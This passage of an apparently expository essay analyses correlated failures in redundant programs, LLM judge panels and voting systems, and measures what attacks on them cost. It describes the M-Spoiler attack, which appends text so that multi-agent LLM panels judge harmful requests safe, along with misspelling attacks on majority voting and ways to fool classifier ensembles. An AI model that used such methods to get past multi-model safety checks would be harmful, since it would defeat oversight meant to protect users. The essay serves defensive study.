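As the group grows, its failure rate approaches the share of inputs with $d$ above one half, plus half the share with $d$ exactly one half. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which a group of seven programs failed less often than a group of any other size, because adding programs beyond seven increased failures on the hardest inputs more than it reduced them on easier ones.

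Shared difficulty can increase the number of programs needed for a given reliability, even when no input makes most programs fail. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. Five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if errors were independent, but in the example it takes 17. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of $d$ for real software, so they invented these distributions to see what could happen.

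### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson measured failures in 27 programs, each written by a different student for the same simplified anti-missile system. Nine of the students were at one American university and 18 at another. The system reads radar data, checks a list of geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 yes/no results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

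The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But some inputs defeated as many as eight of the 27 at once, and the number of coincident failures was far too high for independence. Knight and Leveson later published the failure rate for groups of three. Per million inputs, the comparison is:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program | 700 |
| Majority of three | 40 |
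| Majority of three, if errors were independent | about 1.5 |

Voting made the system about 17 times more reliable, but it would have made it nearly 500 times more reliable if the errors had been independent. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, which is consistent with the errors coming from shared difficulty.

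The result angered some supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics made several objections:

- UCLA's own experiments had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that those experiments never tested for independence, and that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. Many of their own coincident failures came from apparently unrelated mistakes in different parts of the programs.
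- The programmers were students working casually, and 200 tests were too few. The reply was that the students had already tested their programs, which failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Another study had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to uncover the faults behind coincident failures.
- A six-page specification left little room for variety. Knight and Leveson said it was short because it described only what the program should do. UCLA's 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which would make programs more alike.
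- If two programs fail in different ways, the voter sees no majority and can raise an alarm, so the group has not produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no result when it needs one has also failed.

The last objection matters more for security than for reliability. An attacker who only wants to stop a group needs members to fail together, but an attacker who wants a particular wrong decision needs them to fail in the same way. On a yes/no question these requirements are the same, because there is only one wrong answer.

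Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. A NASA-led group that included one of their critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and reached the same conclusion. The critics had better reason to doubt how far one small student exercise applies to industrial software, but Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for the problem in their experiment and that nobody should assume it elsewhere without evidence.

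### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and asked each combination for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 tests and were then run on the million random inputs.

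At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 if errors had been independent. Different programming languages and different companies' agents did not prevent this. Voting still helped:

| | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the average of 387. Without it, the average would be 173. Much of the improvement therefore comes from outvoting that one program.

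Shared errors do more harm when an attacker chooses the inputs. The published counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on another ten. If that pattern is right, a program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of failing on those 419 inputs and a random group of three has a 31% chance, so voting gives little protection against an attacker who uses them.

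Most of these failures come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A faulty program would therefore report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. Random inputs rarely expose the mistake, but somebody who knows about it can trigger it repeatedly with flat triangles like this one.

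Some of the other failures are debatable. The specification is unclear about how to measure a certain angle, and the two natural methods can give different answers when the angle is extremely close to a limit. A program that chose the method not used for grading counted as failing, even though it arguably met its specification. An attack using such an input would come closer to being strict, as with the ambiguous data formats that split networks of computers.

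Ron and colleagues tested only one problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 224 programming problems with 12 models and five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and let the rest vote in groups. On average, a single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a group of five 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what independent errors would have produced, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

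Nogueira and colleagues also separated typical inputs from edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. Programs failed together more often than they would by chance on both, but the excess was larger on edge cases. Attackers usually look at edge cases first, so averages over typical inputs probably understate the shared failures they can find.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Panels of language models that grade or check text show the same pattern. To describe it with one number, researchers borrow a formula from survey sampling. Suppose $k$ judges each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is $\phi$. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors give no information about the other's, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The average of the $k$ errors then has variance

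$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\phi\bigr)$$

The average of $n$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, known as the Kish effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges on this task was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

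Kohli also simulated what the panel would have scored if each judge had kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Accuracy if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| Same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
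| Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

On three of the four tasks, the best judge alone beat the panel. A panel can still be a sensible choice because people may not know in advance which judge is best, but it is a much weaker safeguard than nine independent opinions would be. Giving more weight to accurate judges barely helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.94.

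On the main task, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with around 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A company that sends only split decisions to a human reviewer would miss these errors.

The figures for the first three tasks probably make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. The "correct" answer is the one that most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided, so a model that sides with a large minority is not clearly wrong. But the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, gave the lowest figure. Ten human annotators did better, and were worth between four and six votes by the same measure.

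### What ordinary inputs can and cannot show

None of these studies included an attacker. They used random, typical or difficult inputs and measured how often members happened to fail together. A high rate of coincident failure shows that a group is vulnerable, since inputs that fool most of its members are common enough to turn up by chance. It doesn't show how much work an attacker would need to find such an input on purpose, or whether the attacker could choose which wrong decision the group makes.

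A low error rate shows even less about whether a group can resist attack. Suppose each of nine members fails independently on 10% of inputs, but one input in a million makes all nine fail. The correlation between members is almost zero, so the formula gives 8.999 effective votes, and the majority is wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand. The group looks excellent by every measure in this section so far, yet an attacker who finds such an input can make it fail every time. A million random tests would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing every such input.

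### Attacks built with knowledge of one member

An attacker rarely has access to every member of a group. But an input built to fool one member may also fool the others, which researchers call transfer. Adversarial images often transfer in this way.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, tested whether attacks transfer among language models. Their attack, M-Spoiler, produces a string of text to add to a request, and assumes that the attacker knows one member completely and nothing about the rest. In the main test, two models discussed whether a harmful request was harmful or safe, and the attack succeeded only if both agreed that it was safe. Without an attack, they did so at most 2.5% of the time.

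The table shows how often the attack succeeded for three choices of the member the attacker knew:

| Known member | Other member: Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2 | Mistral | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 57.6% | 96.5% | 7.6% | 98.6% | 20.1% | 15.3% |
| Mistral | 78.5% | 97.2% | 13.2% | 61.8% | 100% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 | 15.2% | 100% | 5.8% | 20.1% | 30.1% | 6.4% |

When both members were the same model, the attack almost always worked, so the second copy added almost no protection. When the models differed, success depended heavily on which two they were and which one the attacker knew. An attacker who knew Qwen2 defeated the pair of Qwen2 and Llama 3 in 96.5% of cases, but one who knew Llama 3 defeated the same pair in only 20.1%. A defender therefore cannot judge a pair only by how different its members seem, because it also matters which member an outsider can study.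 Anyone can download a model whose weights are public.

A simpler attack, designed for a single model rather than a group, did worse than M-Spoiler. Built on Qwen2, it still succeeded in 72.9% of cases against the pair with Llama 3 and 25.7% against the pair with Llama 2. M-Spoiler's success rate against the pair with Llama 2 rose from 57.6% to 95.1% when the attack only had to prevent the correct decision, not make both models call the request safe.

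The attack tended to succeed less often as Liu and colleagues added members to the group. This decline continued up to their largest test, in which the attacker knew one model among 100 copies of Llama 3. In some tests, however, larger groups were easier to mislead when the proportion of known members stayed the same. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew none of the members and stronger when the attacker knew all of them.

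The models exchanged messages before deciding, so these results don't measure shared errors alone. The second model may have misread the altered request itself, or the first model's messages may have changed its answer. In either case, the attacker wrote only the input and controlled neither model. Most of the models were small and released in 2023 and 2024. The attack still worked in 89.6% of cases on a larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, but there is no comparable test on the frontier models of 2026.

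Liu and colleagues tried two defences. Asking each model to check its own answer before the discussion reduced the attack's success somewhat. Rejecting requests that contain very improbable text worked well against the strings in the main test but largely failed against attacks that read more like normal writing.

### Spelling mistakes and repeated samples

Many systems ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, so the group's members are samples that differ only by chance. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, tested whether such a group can cope with badly typed questions. They gave mathematics problems to six open models, sampled up to 25 answers to each one, and altered the questions in three ways. They scattered punctuation through the text, replaced words with misspellings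 that people had made on Wikipedia, and used a published set of typing errors that other researchers had designed to mislead models.

More samples made every model more accurate. Average accuracy across all models and conditions rose from 65.8% with one sample to 77.4% with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five. With voting over five samples, most models did about as well on questions with light punctuation noise as on clean ones.

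Real misspellings were harder to overcome. They lowered accuracy by about 8% however many samples were in the vote, and with 25 samples they still typically turned more than 10% of correct answers into wrong ones. They also did more damage than the errors designed to mislead, but those errors came from an existing collection. An attacker who could test many misspellings on the model before choosing one would presumably do better.

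Eckhardt and Lee's model offers a plausible explanation. For each question, let $d$ be the probability that one sample is wrong, and suppose that all wrong samples give the same answer. A stray comma that raises $d$ from 5% to 10% hardly affects the majority vote of nine samples. A misspelling that changes the apparent meaning of a key word might raise $d$ from 40% to 60%, which would raise the chance that the majority is wrong from 27% to 73%. Sampling again doesn't help because every sample is generated from the same misspelled question. This would also explain why voting recovered least on the hardest problems, where $d$ was already high.

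### Choosing members that fail differently

An obvious response is to build a group from members with different weaknesses. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, set out an extension of the model, due to Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, for programs that come from deliberately different methods. If $d_A(x)$ and $d_B(x)$ are the shares of programs from methods A and B that fail on input $x$, then

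$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[d_A]\,E[d_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(d_A, d_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With negative covariance, members can in principle fail together less often than independent members would. Suppose three methods each produce programs that fail half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the rest, with no overlap between the methods' hard inputs. In a group with one program from each method, two programs never fail at once, so even an attacker who knows all the hard inputs cannot make a majority fail.

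Methods that make different errors are hard to find. Changing the programming language or the agent did not make the programs' errors more different in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Changing the prompt made almost no difference in Nogueira and colleagues' study, even when they asked for unconventional solutions. Changing the model helped more, and some pairs of models shared far fewer errors than others. But models from different companies can still fail in similar ways. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

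Halving the average correlation in that panel, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise its value from 2.2 votes to 3.5. To find members with correlation that low, a designer has to measure which inputs each candidate fails on and, ideally, which attacks transfer between candidates.

Differential testing can also make programs less diverse, because it leaves their shared errors in place. Popov and Littlewood expected that whenever this kind of testing made programs more reliable, it would also make them more alike. It is still usually worth doing, since it removes errors that would otherwise add to the shared ones. Afterward, though, agreement among the programs is weaker evidence that they are right.

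## Recognising these attacks and measuring their cost

When a group makes a wrong decision, an investigator can change the members, the aggregation rule or the question, one at a time, to find out which was at fault. Almost every group fails on some input, so a designer also needs to know how hard that input is to find and deliver.

### Finding where the fault lies

The test has three steps:

1. Run every member on the original input and on the attacked one. Record what each member received, how it voted and how confident it was.
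2. Keep the recorded outputs and apply a different rule to them.
3. Keep the rule and replace some or all of the members.

In the example of the three virus scanners, the average score for a harmful file fell from 0.60 to 0.40, but no scanner changed its vote. A majority vote on the same outputs still gives "harmful", so the attack depended on averaging, which lets one scanner's confidence outweigh two votes. Replacing scanner 3, which scored the file 0.10, with a copy of scanner 1 raises the average to 0.55 and corrects the decision, so the attack also needed a scanner that was already wrong.

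| Votes on the attacked input | Same outputs, different rule | Same rule, different members | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as before | right | wrong | the rule is at fault |
| same as before | right | right | the rule gives some members too much influence |
| most are now wrong | wrong | right | the members share an error |
| most are now wrong | wrong | wrong | the input or the evidence would mislead almost anyone |

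The cascade attack, for instance, can move a certificate from one model to another without changing any label, so the record immediately points to the rule.

The test needs an extra step if the attacker chose the questions. When three reviewers each object to a different check, their recorded votes pass the program under any rule that needs only a simple majority on each check. The investigator also has to ask them whether they would approve the program as a whole.

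A language model may answer the same input differently each time, so one run on each input proves little. If a model approves the original input in 3 of 20 runs and the altered one in 17 of 20, the attack has clearly affected its vote. When members discuss a question before voting, recording their answers before the discussion helps distinguish members that misread the input from members that others persuaded.

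The test doesn't show whether a member was sound, because that depends on its specification. It also doesn't show that the replacement rule is safer, because the attacker chose this input to defeat the old rule and might have found another to defeat the new one.

### Three costs

Suppose the group decides correctly on input $x$, and let $c(x')$ be the attacker's cost of using $x'$ instead. Three minimum costs are useful:

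- $C_{\text{group}}$ is the lowest cost of an input on which the group's decision is wrong.
- $C_{\text{member}}$ is the lowest cost of an input on which at least one member is wrong.
- $C_{\text{unchanged}}$ is the lowest cost of an input on which the group's decision is wrong although every member votes as it did on $x$.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined this kind of minimum for a single classifier. For a spam filter, it might be the fewest words a spammer has to add or disguise to get a message through.

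If the rule uses only votes on a fixed question, $C_{\text{unchanged}}$ is infinite. The decision is $A(v_1, \dots, v_n)$, so if no vote changes, the decision cannot change either. For the three scanners, the costs depend on the rule:

| | Majority vote | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| $C_{\text{member}}$ | 0, because scanner 3 is already wrong | 0, for the same reason |
| $C_{\text{unchanged}}$ | infinite | at most the cost of the attacker's change to the file |
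| $C_{\text{group}}$ | the cost of fooling scanner 1 or 2 while scanner 3 stays wrong | at most the cost of the attacker's change to the file |

A majority vote also sets a lower bound on $C_{\text{group}}$. To defeat a group of five, an attacker has to fool three members with one input, which costs at least as much as fooling the third weakest alone. If the cheapest inputs that fool each member cost 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, defeating the group costs at least 4. It may cost much more, because the input that fools the third member may not fool the two weaker ones. The bound does not hold when a group votes on several checks, because every member can then be right about the outcome while the group is wrong.

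### How far an attacker has to move an input

How much $C_{\text{group}}$ exceeds the cost of fooling one member depends on whether the same change works on many members. Simple geometry shows how much this matters. Suppose each member changes its vote when the attacker moves the input a distance of 1 in a direction particular to that member. If $w_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in member $i$'s direction and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the member flips when

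$$w_i \cdot \delta \ge 1$$

If all the directions coincide, a perturbation of length 1 flips every member. If they are at right angles to each other, the attacker has to move 1 unit in each of $m$ directions to flip $m$ members, which by Pythagoras's theorem takes a perturbation of length $\sqrt{m}$. Defeating a group of 101 members then means flipping 51 of them, which takes a length of $\sqrt{51}$, or about 7.1.

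Between these extremes, suppose the cosine of the angle between any two directions is $\rho$, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles. The shortest perturbation that flips $m$ members then has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}}$$

The fraction is the same as the formula for the effective number of votes, with similar directions in place of correlated errors. For a group of 101:

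| Cosine between directions | Perturbation needed to flip 51 members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 7.1 |
| −0.01 | 10.1 |

Even slight similarity removes most of the benefit. With a cosine of 0.1, adding members can never raise the cost above 3.2. The last row is the best possible case because 101 directions cannot all be farther apart.

Christiano hoped that each round of security amplification would multiply the difficulty of an attack. Adding members at right angles achieves much less, since a designer needs about four times as many members to double the length of the perturbation an attacker must make. Making it a million times longer would take about two trillion members. Building groups out of groups of three multiplies the length by 1.4 each round but triples the number of members. Christiano's plan avoids this growth by replacing each group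 with a single trained system. Copies of one system share its weaknesses, so the gain has to come from dividing the question.

Real classifiers have curved boundaries, but researchers use similar geometry to estimate how much members' weaknesses overlap. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) uses the cosine between two members' gradients, which is ideally −1. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) estimates the share of directions that lower every member's confidence, which is ideally zero.

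An attack can be easy to compute even when very few directions work. With 51 members whose gradients are at right angles, only one direction in about two quadrillion lowers every member's confidence. Random guessing would almost never find one, but an attacker who knows the gradients can compute one immediately by adding them up.

The result also depends on how the limit on the attacker measures the size of a perturbation. *D4* (2022) describes a deepfake detector whose members use separate features of an image, so their gradients are at right angles. Suppose each of 101 such members flips if every number it reads changes by 0.01. Changing every number in the image by 0.01 then flips all of them. This perturbation's Euclidean length is about 10 times that of one that flips a single member, but the largest change to any number is still 0.01. Since tests on image classifiers often limit only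 the largest change, separate features may add much less protection than one would expect from the right angles.

### How many votes have to change

The simplest unit for measuring an attack on an election is the vote. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) defines the margin of victory as the smallest number of votes that must change to alter the outcome. If a yes/no vote among nine members ends 7 to 2, the margin is three, because changing three votes makes it 4 to 5.

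Bribery is a closely related problem. In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, Faliszewski and colleagues define it as making a chosen candidate win by changing at most $k$ voters' preferences or, if voters have different prices, by spending at most $k$ dollars. *The Complexity of Online Bribery in Sequential Elections* (2019) points out that "bribery" covers any situation in which changing each member's vote has a cost, so a lawful campaign deciding which voters to visit faces the same problem.

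In *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, Xia (2012) studied elections with a fixed number of options, where each of $n$ voters chooses independently from the same distribution. Xia proved that, for almost all common voting rules, as $n$ grows, the number of votes an attacker has to change, add or delete almost certainly falls into one of four classes: zero, roughly proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, roughly proportional to $n$, or infinite because the goal is impossible.

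For example, if 10,000 voters each toss a fair coin, the number of "yes" votes typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so changing about 50 votes is usually enough. If each voter says yes with probability 60%, the attacker has to change about 1,000. Xia's theorem doesn't specify how large an election has to be before this pattern appears, so it is little help with a panel of nine. It also doesn't cover attackers who add or remove options. Their attacks are more naturally measured by the number of options they add or remove, such as the number of copied models on a leaderboard.

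A margin can badly overstate a decision's security when one input reaches every member. *Coalition Tactics* (2026), which studies bribery in parliamentary elections, treats the cost of bribing several voters as the sum of their prices. But if nine language models vote 9 to 0, the margin is five because five votes must change to reverse the result, and a single misleading sentence may change all five as easily as one.

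Adding up prices makes more sense when the attacker has to break into members separately. In *Resource-based Corruptions and the Combinatorics of Hidden Diversity*, Garay, Johnson and colleagues studied an attacker who knows the prices but not which member has which price. Suppose 50 of 101 members cost 1 each to hijack, one costs 100, and the other 50 cost a million each. An attacker who can tell them apart gets a majority for 150. An attacker who can't might spend 1 on every member, which captures the 50 cheapest, and then spend 99 more on each of the rest in turn until the one that costs 100 is captured. This costs about 2,700 on average.

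Garay and colleagues proved that hiding how much work it takes to break into each member can multiply the total work an attacker needs by any factor, given enough members and a suitable mix of difficulty among them. Their result assumes that the work of breaking into several members adds up, so it gives no guarantee against one input that fools many members at once.

### Queries and computing time

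An attack can be easy to carry out but hard to find. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that blocks every input except two. The attacker already knows one of them, but the other would be much easier to use. If inputs have 40 yes/no features, there are about a trillion possibilities, and the attacker learns almost nothing from querying the classifier until they happen to try the right one.

Simple classifiers are much easier to search. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted features and blocks any input whose total is above a threshold. An attacker who has one blocked input and one allowed input can test the point halfway between them, see whether it is blocked, and keep halving the interval that contains the boundary. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance. Similar searches on each feature reveal the weights, and therefore the smallest change that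 would get a blocked input through.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the method to classifiers for which either the blocked or the allowed inputs form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The attacker can find a nearly optimal allowed input with a manageable number of queries, without working out the whole boundary. This also applies to a group in which every member is a linear classifier and any member can veto an input, because the inputs that pass all the members form a convex region. This kind of search therefore still works when more linear members are given a veto.

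Defeating a majority of many linear classifiers can be harder. Perdomo and Singer showed that $n$ classifiers with $k$ labels divide the inputs into as many as $k^n$ regions, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ for 101 members and two labels, and that finding the best attack is NP-hard when the group is large. But if one small enough perturbation fools every member, a standard method efficiently finds a nearly optimal attack. Such perturbations often existed in their experiments, so worst-case hardness is weak protection here, as it is in elections.

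### Bits of search

Christiano proposed a unit that measures how hard an attack is to find by chance. Imagine someone with no wish to cause harm who picks questions at random, using a mixture of strategies such as typing random characters, thinking of an event in their life or taking one piece of a larger question. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that they pick question $Q$, its complexity is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

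With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack on a careful person, but quite unsafe assuming this of $10^{30}$ (about 100 bits). Testing at the smaller scale is feasible. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds could produce about 2 million in a working year, and Christiano suspected that looking for attacks with a little effort would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling.

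If $10^8$ random questions contained no attack, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in every 100 million questions are attacks. Checking $10^{30}$ questions directly would take about 30 trillion years at a billion questions a second.

The same measure shows when dividing a question makes it simpler. Suppose that half the time, the imaginary person picks a random question and then one of its $N$ subquestions. A subquestion that arises from many different questions comes up often, so it has low complexity. Christiano calculated that a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from if no single question accounts for more than $1/(2N)$ of the ways it could have arisen. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion has to lose about five bits of information about the original. The subquestion "when did [a] happen?" probably meets this condition.

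Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected somebody to improve on it. One difficulty is that attackers don't draw inputs at random. A particular adversarial perturbation might have a complexity of thousands of bits, yet someone who can compute a classifier's gradient may find it in less than a second.

### Promises that cost nothing

Money is a natural unit of cost when the members are people or companies, but the amount an attacker must have available can differ greatly from the amount they spend. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an extreme case, Andrew Miller's attack on groups that pay voters for agreeing with the majority.

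Suppose 101 people vote on whether a claim is true. Each receives \$10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The claim is false, and if everyone expects the others to be honest, honesty pays. An attacker now promises \$11 to everyone who votes "true", but only if the majority votes "false". Each voter then faces these payments:

| | You vote "false" | You vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
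| Majority votes "false" | \$10 | \$11 |
| Majority votes "true" | \$0 | \$10 |

Voting "true" pays more in both rows. If the other 100 people split evenly, the voter decides the result and gets \$10 either way. So voters who care only about money all vote "true". The attacker wins and owes nothing, because the promise applies only if the attack fails.

The attacker spends nothing, but the promise has to be credible. At most 50 people can vote "true" while the majority votes "false", so the attacker needs to have \$550 available. An automatic contract that holds the money can convince the voters that the promise will be kept.

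Buterin discusses a defence in which voters put down deposits, and those in the minority lose more of their deposit the closer the vote is. With deposits of \$1,000, the attacker has to promise each voter more than \$1,010, which raises the budget to more than \$50,000, though the attacker still pays nothing if the attack works.

Some people would say that this attack compromises every member, because the voters' task was to report the truth and each of them knowingly reports a falsehood. The attacker's promise determines their votes as effectively as direct control would. The attack is strict only if the voters' specification is to earn as much as possible, and nobody would design a voting system for that purpose.

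*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) had already described a version closer to strict. Three neighbours vote on selling a shared green space to a developer, and each would lose $\theta$ if the sale went ahead. The developer promises slightly more than $\theta$ to any neighbour who votes yes together with exactly one other. If a neighbour's vote decides the result, the payment more than covers the loss. If it doesn't, the neighbour loses nothing by voting yes, because the result would be the same either way. All three therefore vote yes, so nobody's vote is decisive and the developer pays none of the promised money.

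These neighbours follow their own interests, as voters normally may, yet all end up worse off. According to the published version, *Bribing Voters* (2007), a key condition is that the developer can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Secret ballots can remove that ability, and binding agreements among voters also weaken the attack.

Even without such conditional promises, bribing more people can cost less. In an example from *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, three members would each lose up to 1 from a proposal. A briber who approaches only two of them must pay each of them 1, for a total of 2, because both know that the proposal needs their vote. If the briber approaches all three, each is less likely to be decisive, so slightly more than 8/27 each is enough, or about 0.89 in total. Newman (2023) found a similar effect on blockchains in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive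 Majority Attacks*. A small participant hardly affects whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage, so spreading power over many small participants can make a majority cheaper to buy.

### Bribes in theory and practice

In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) wrote contracts that would automatically pay Ethereum's validators, who vote on its blocks, to break the protocol. They calculated that bribes of less than \$334 could make the network discard a recent block, although validators had staked about \$115 billion. The stake protects against a long takeover but much less against this short attack, for which the protocol does not confiscate any stake.

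The attack also has demanding conditions. The briber must propose two blocks in a row, and a briber with almost no stake needs about 53% of the other validators to accept the bribe. Someone with \$334 therefore can't necessarily carry out the attack whenever they like, despite the low price per vote.

Real people may also refuse bribes. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* reports on a trial of an online court in which paid jurors decided whether pictures showed a "doge", a dog from an internet joke. Attackers submitted pictures of cats and used contracts to guarantee P + epsilon bribes. Jurors sided with the attacker in only about a fifth of the 163 votes where the bribe was guaranteed, and the last round of the largest case ended 24 to 98.

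Kleros, which runs the court, suggests that its early users wanted the project to succeed, and that some may not have understood the offer or trusted the attacker's contract. Several jurors said the bribes were too small. The trial involved only 49 accounts, so it gives little idea of how other people would respond to larger sums.

The cost of bribery also depends on how well the briber can tell how people voted. *B-Privacy* (2025) measures a vote's privacy by the budget a briber would need. A \$10 bribe is worth \$10 to a voter if voting as the briber wants raises their chance of being paid by 100 percentage points. If the published result hides individual votes so well that the chance rises by only 10 points, the briber has to offer \$100 for the same effect.

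*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* points out that judging how likely an attack is to succeed requires a model of what it costs. A proof that a network can tolerate, say, a third of its members being bad doesn't show how likely an attacker is to exceed that share.

### What attacks and proofs establish

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the attack cost, which is the smallest change that succeeds. Only a proof gives a lower bound. If testers defeat a panel with a perturbation of size 1.2, and a valid certificate shows that no change up to 0.5 can succeed, the attack cost is above 0.5 and at most 1.2.

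Members' certificates also give a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a majority vote. If five members are all correct and have certified distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, no perturbation of 0.5 or less can change three votes. Each certificate covers only certain kinds of change. One that covers changes to a picture's colours, for example, gives no guarantee if the picture is rotated.

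A failed search for an attack gives no bound on the size of the perturbation needed. Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack method consistent if it finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists for an input that every member classifies correctly. The attack on averaged gradients was not consistent. For large networks, testers rarely have a practical method they know is consistent, so they usually try several attacks designed for the particular group and report the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

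### When combining weak parts stops adding security

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved a limit on how much adding members can protect an ensemble that chooses a member at random. If an attacker can fool each of five members on half of all inputs, the ensemble's failure rate under attack cannot fall below 10%. With ten such members, the minimum is 5%, since it is inversely proportional to the number of members. Designers would like a proof of faster improvement. If each new member halved the failure rate, for example, ten members would bring it below 0.1%.

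Cryptographers have studied a similar problem, called hardness amplification. Suppose an attacker can solve a certain kind of puzzle half the time. The attacker's chance of solving $k$ independent puzzles at once might seem to be $2^{-k}$, which is less than one in $10^{30}$ for 100 puzzles.

For several kinds of puzzle, cryptographers have proved that enough copies make the chance of solving them all negligible, meaning eventually smaller than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the puzzle size $n$ grows. Further copies may not reduce that chance much more, although many expected them to. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, Dodis, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Counterexamples to Hardness Amplification Beyond Negligible*, constructed weak puzzles for which the chance of breaking all the copies stays above a fixed negligible level, however many copies there are. For instance, the negligible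 function $n^{-\log_2 n}$ equals $2^{-100}$ when $n = 1{,}024$, and an attack could keep that chance of success against a thousand copies or a million.

One construction uses a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. To solve a puzzle, the attacker must build a chain of fingerprints from a given string to a collision, which is two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The attacker can put the strings from all the puzzles at the bottom of a tree and combine their fingerprints in pairs until one remains at the top. A single collision there solves every puzzle, because each string has a path to it. A tree for a million puzzles needs only 20 levels.

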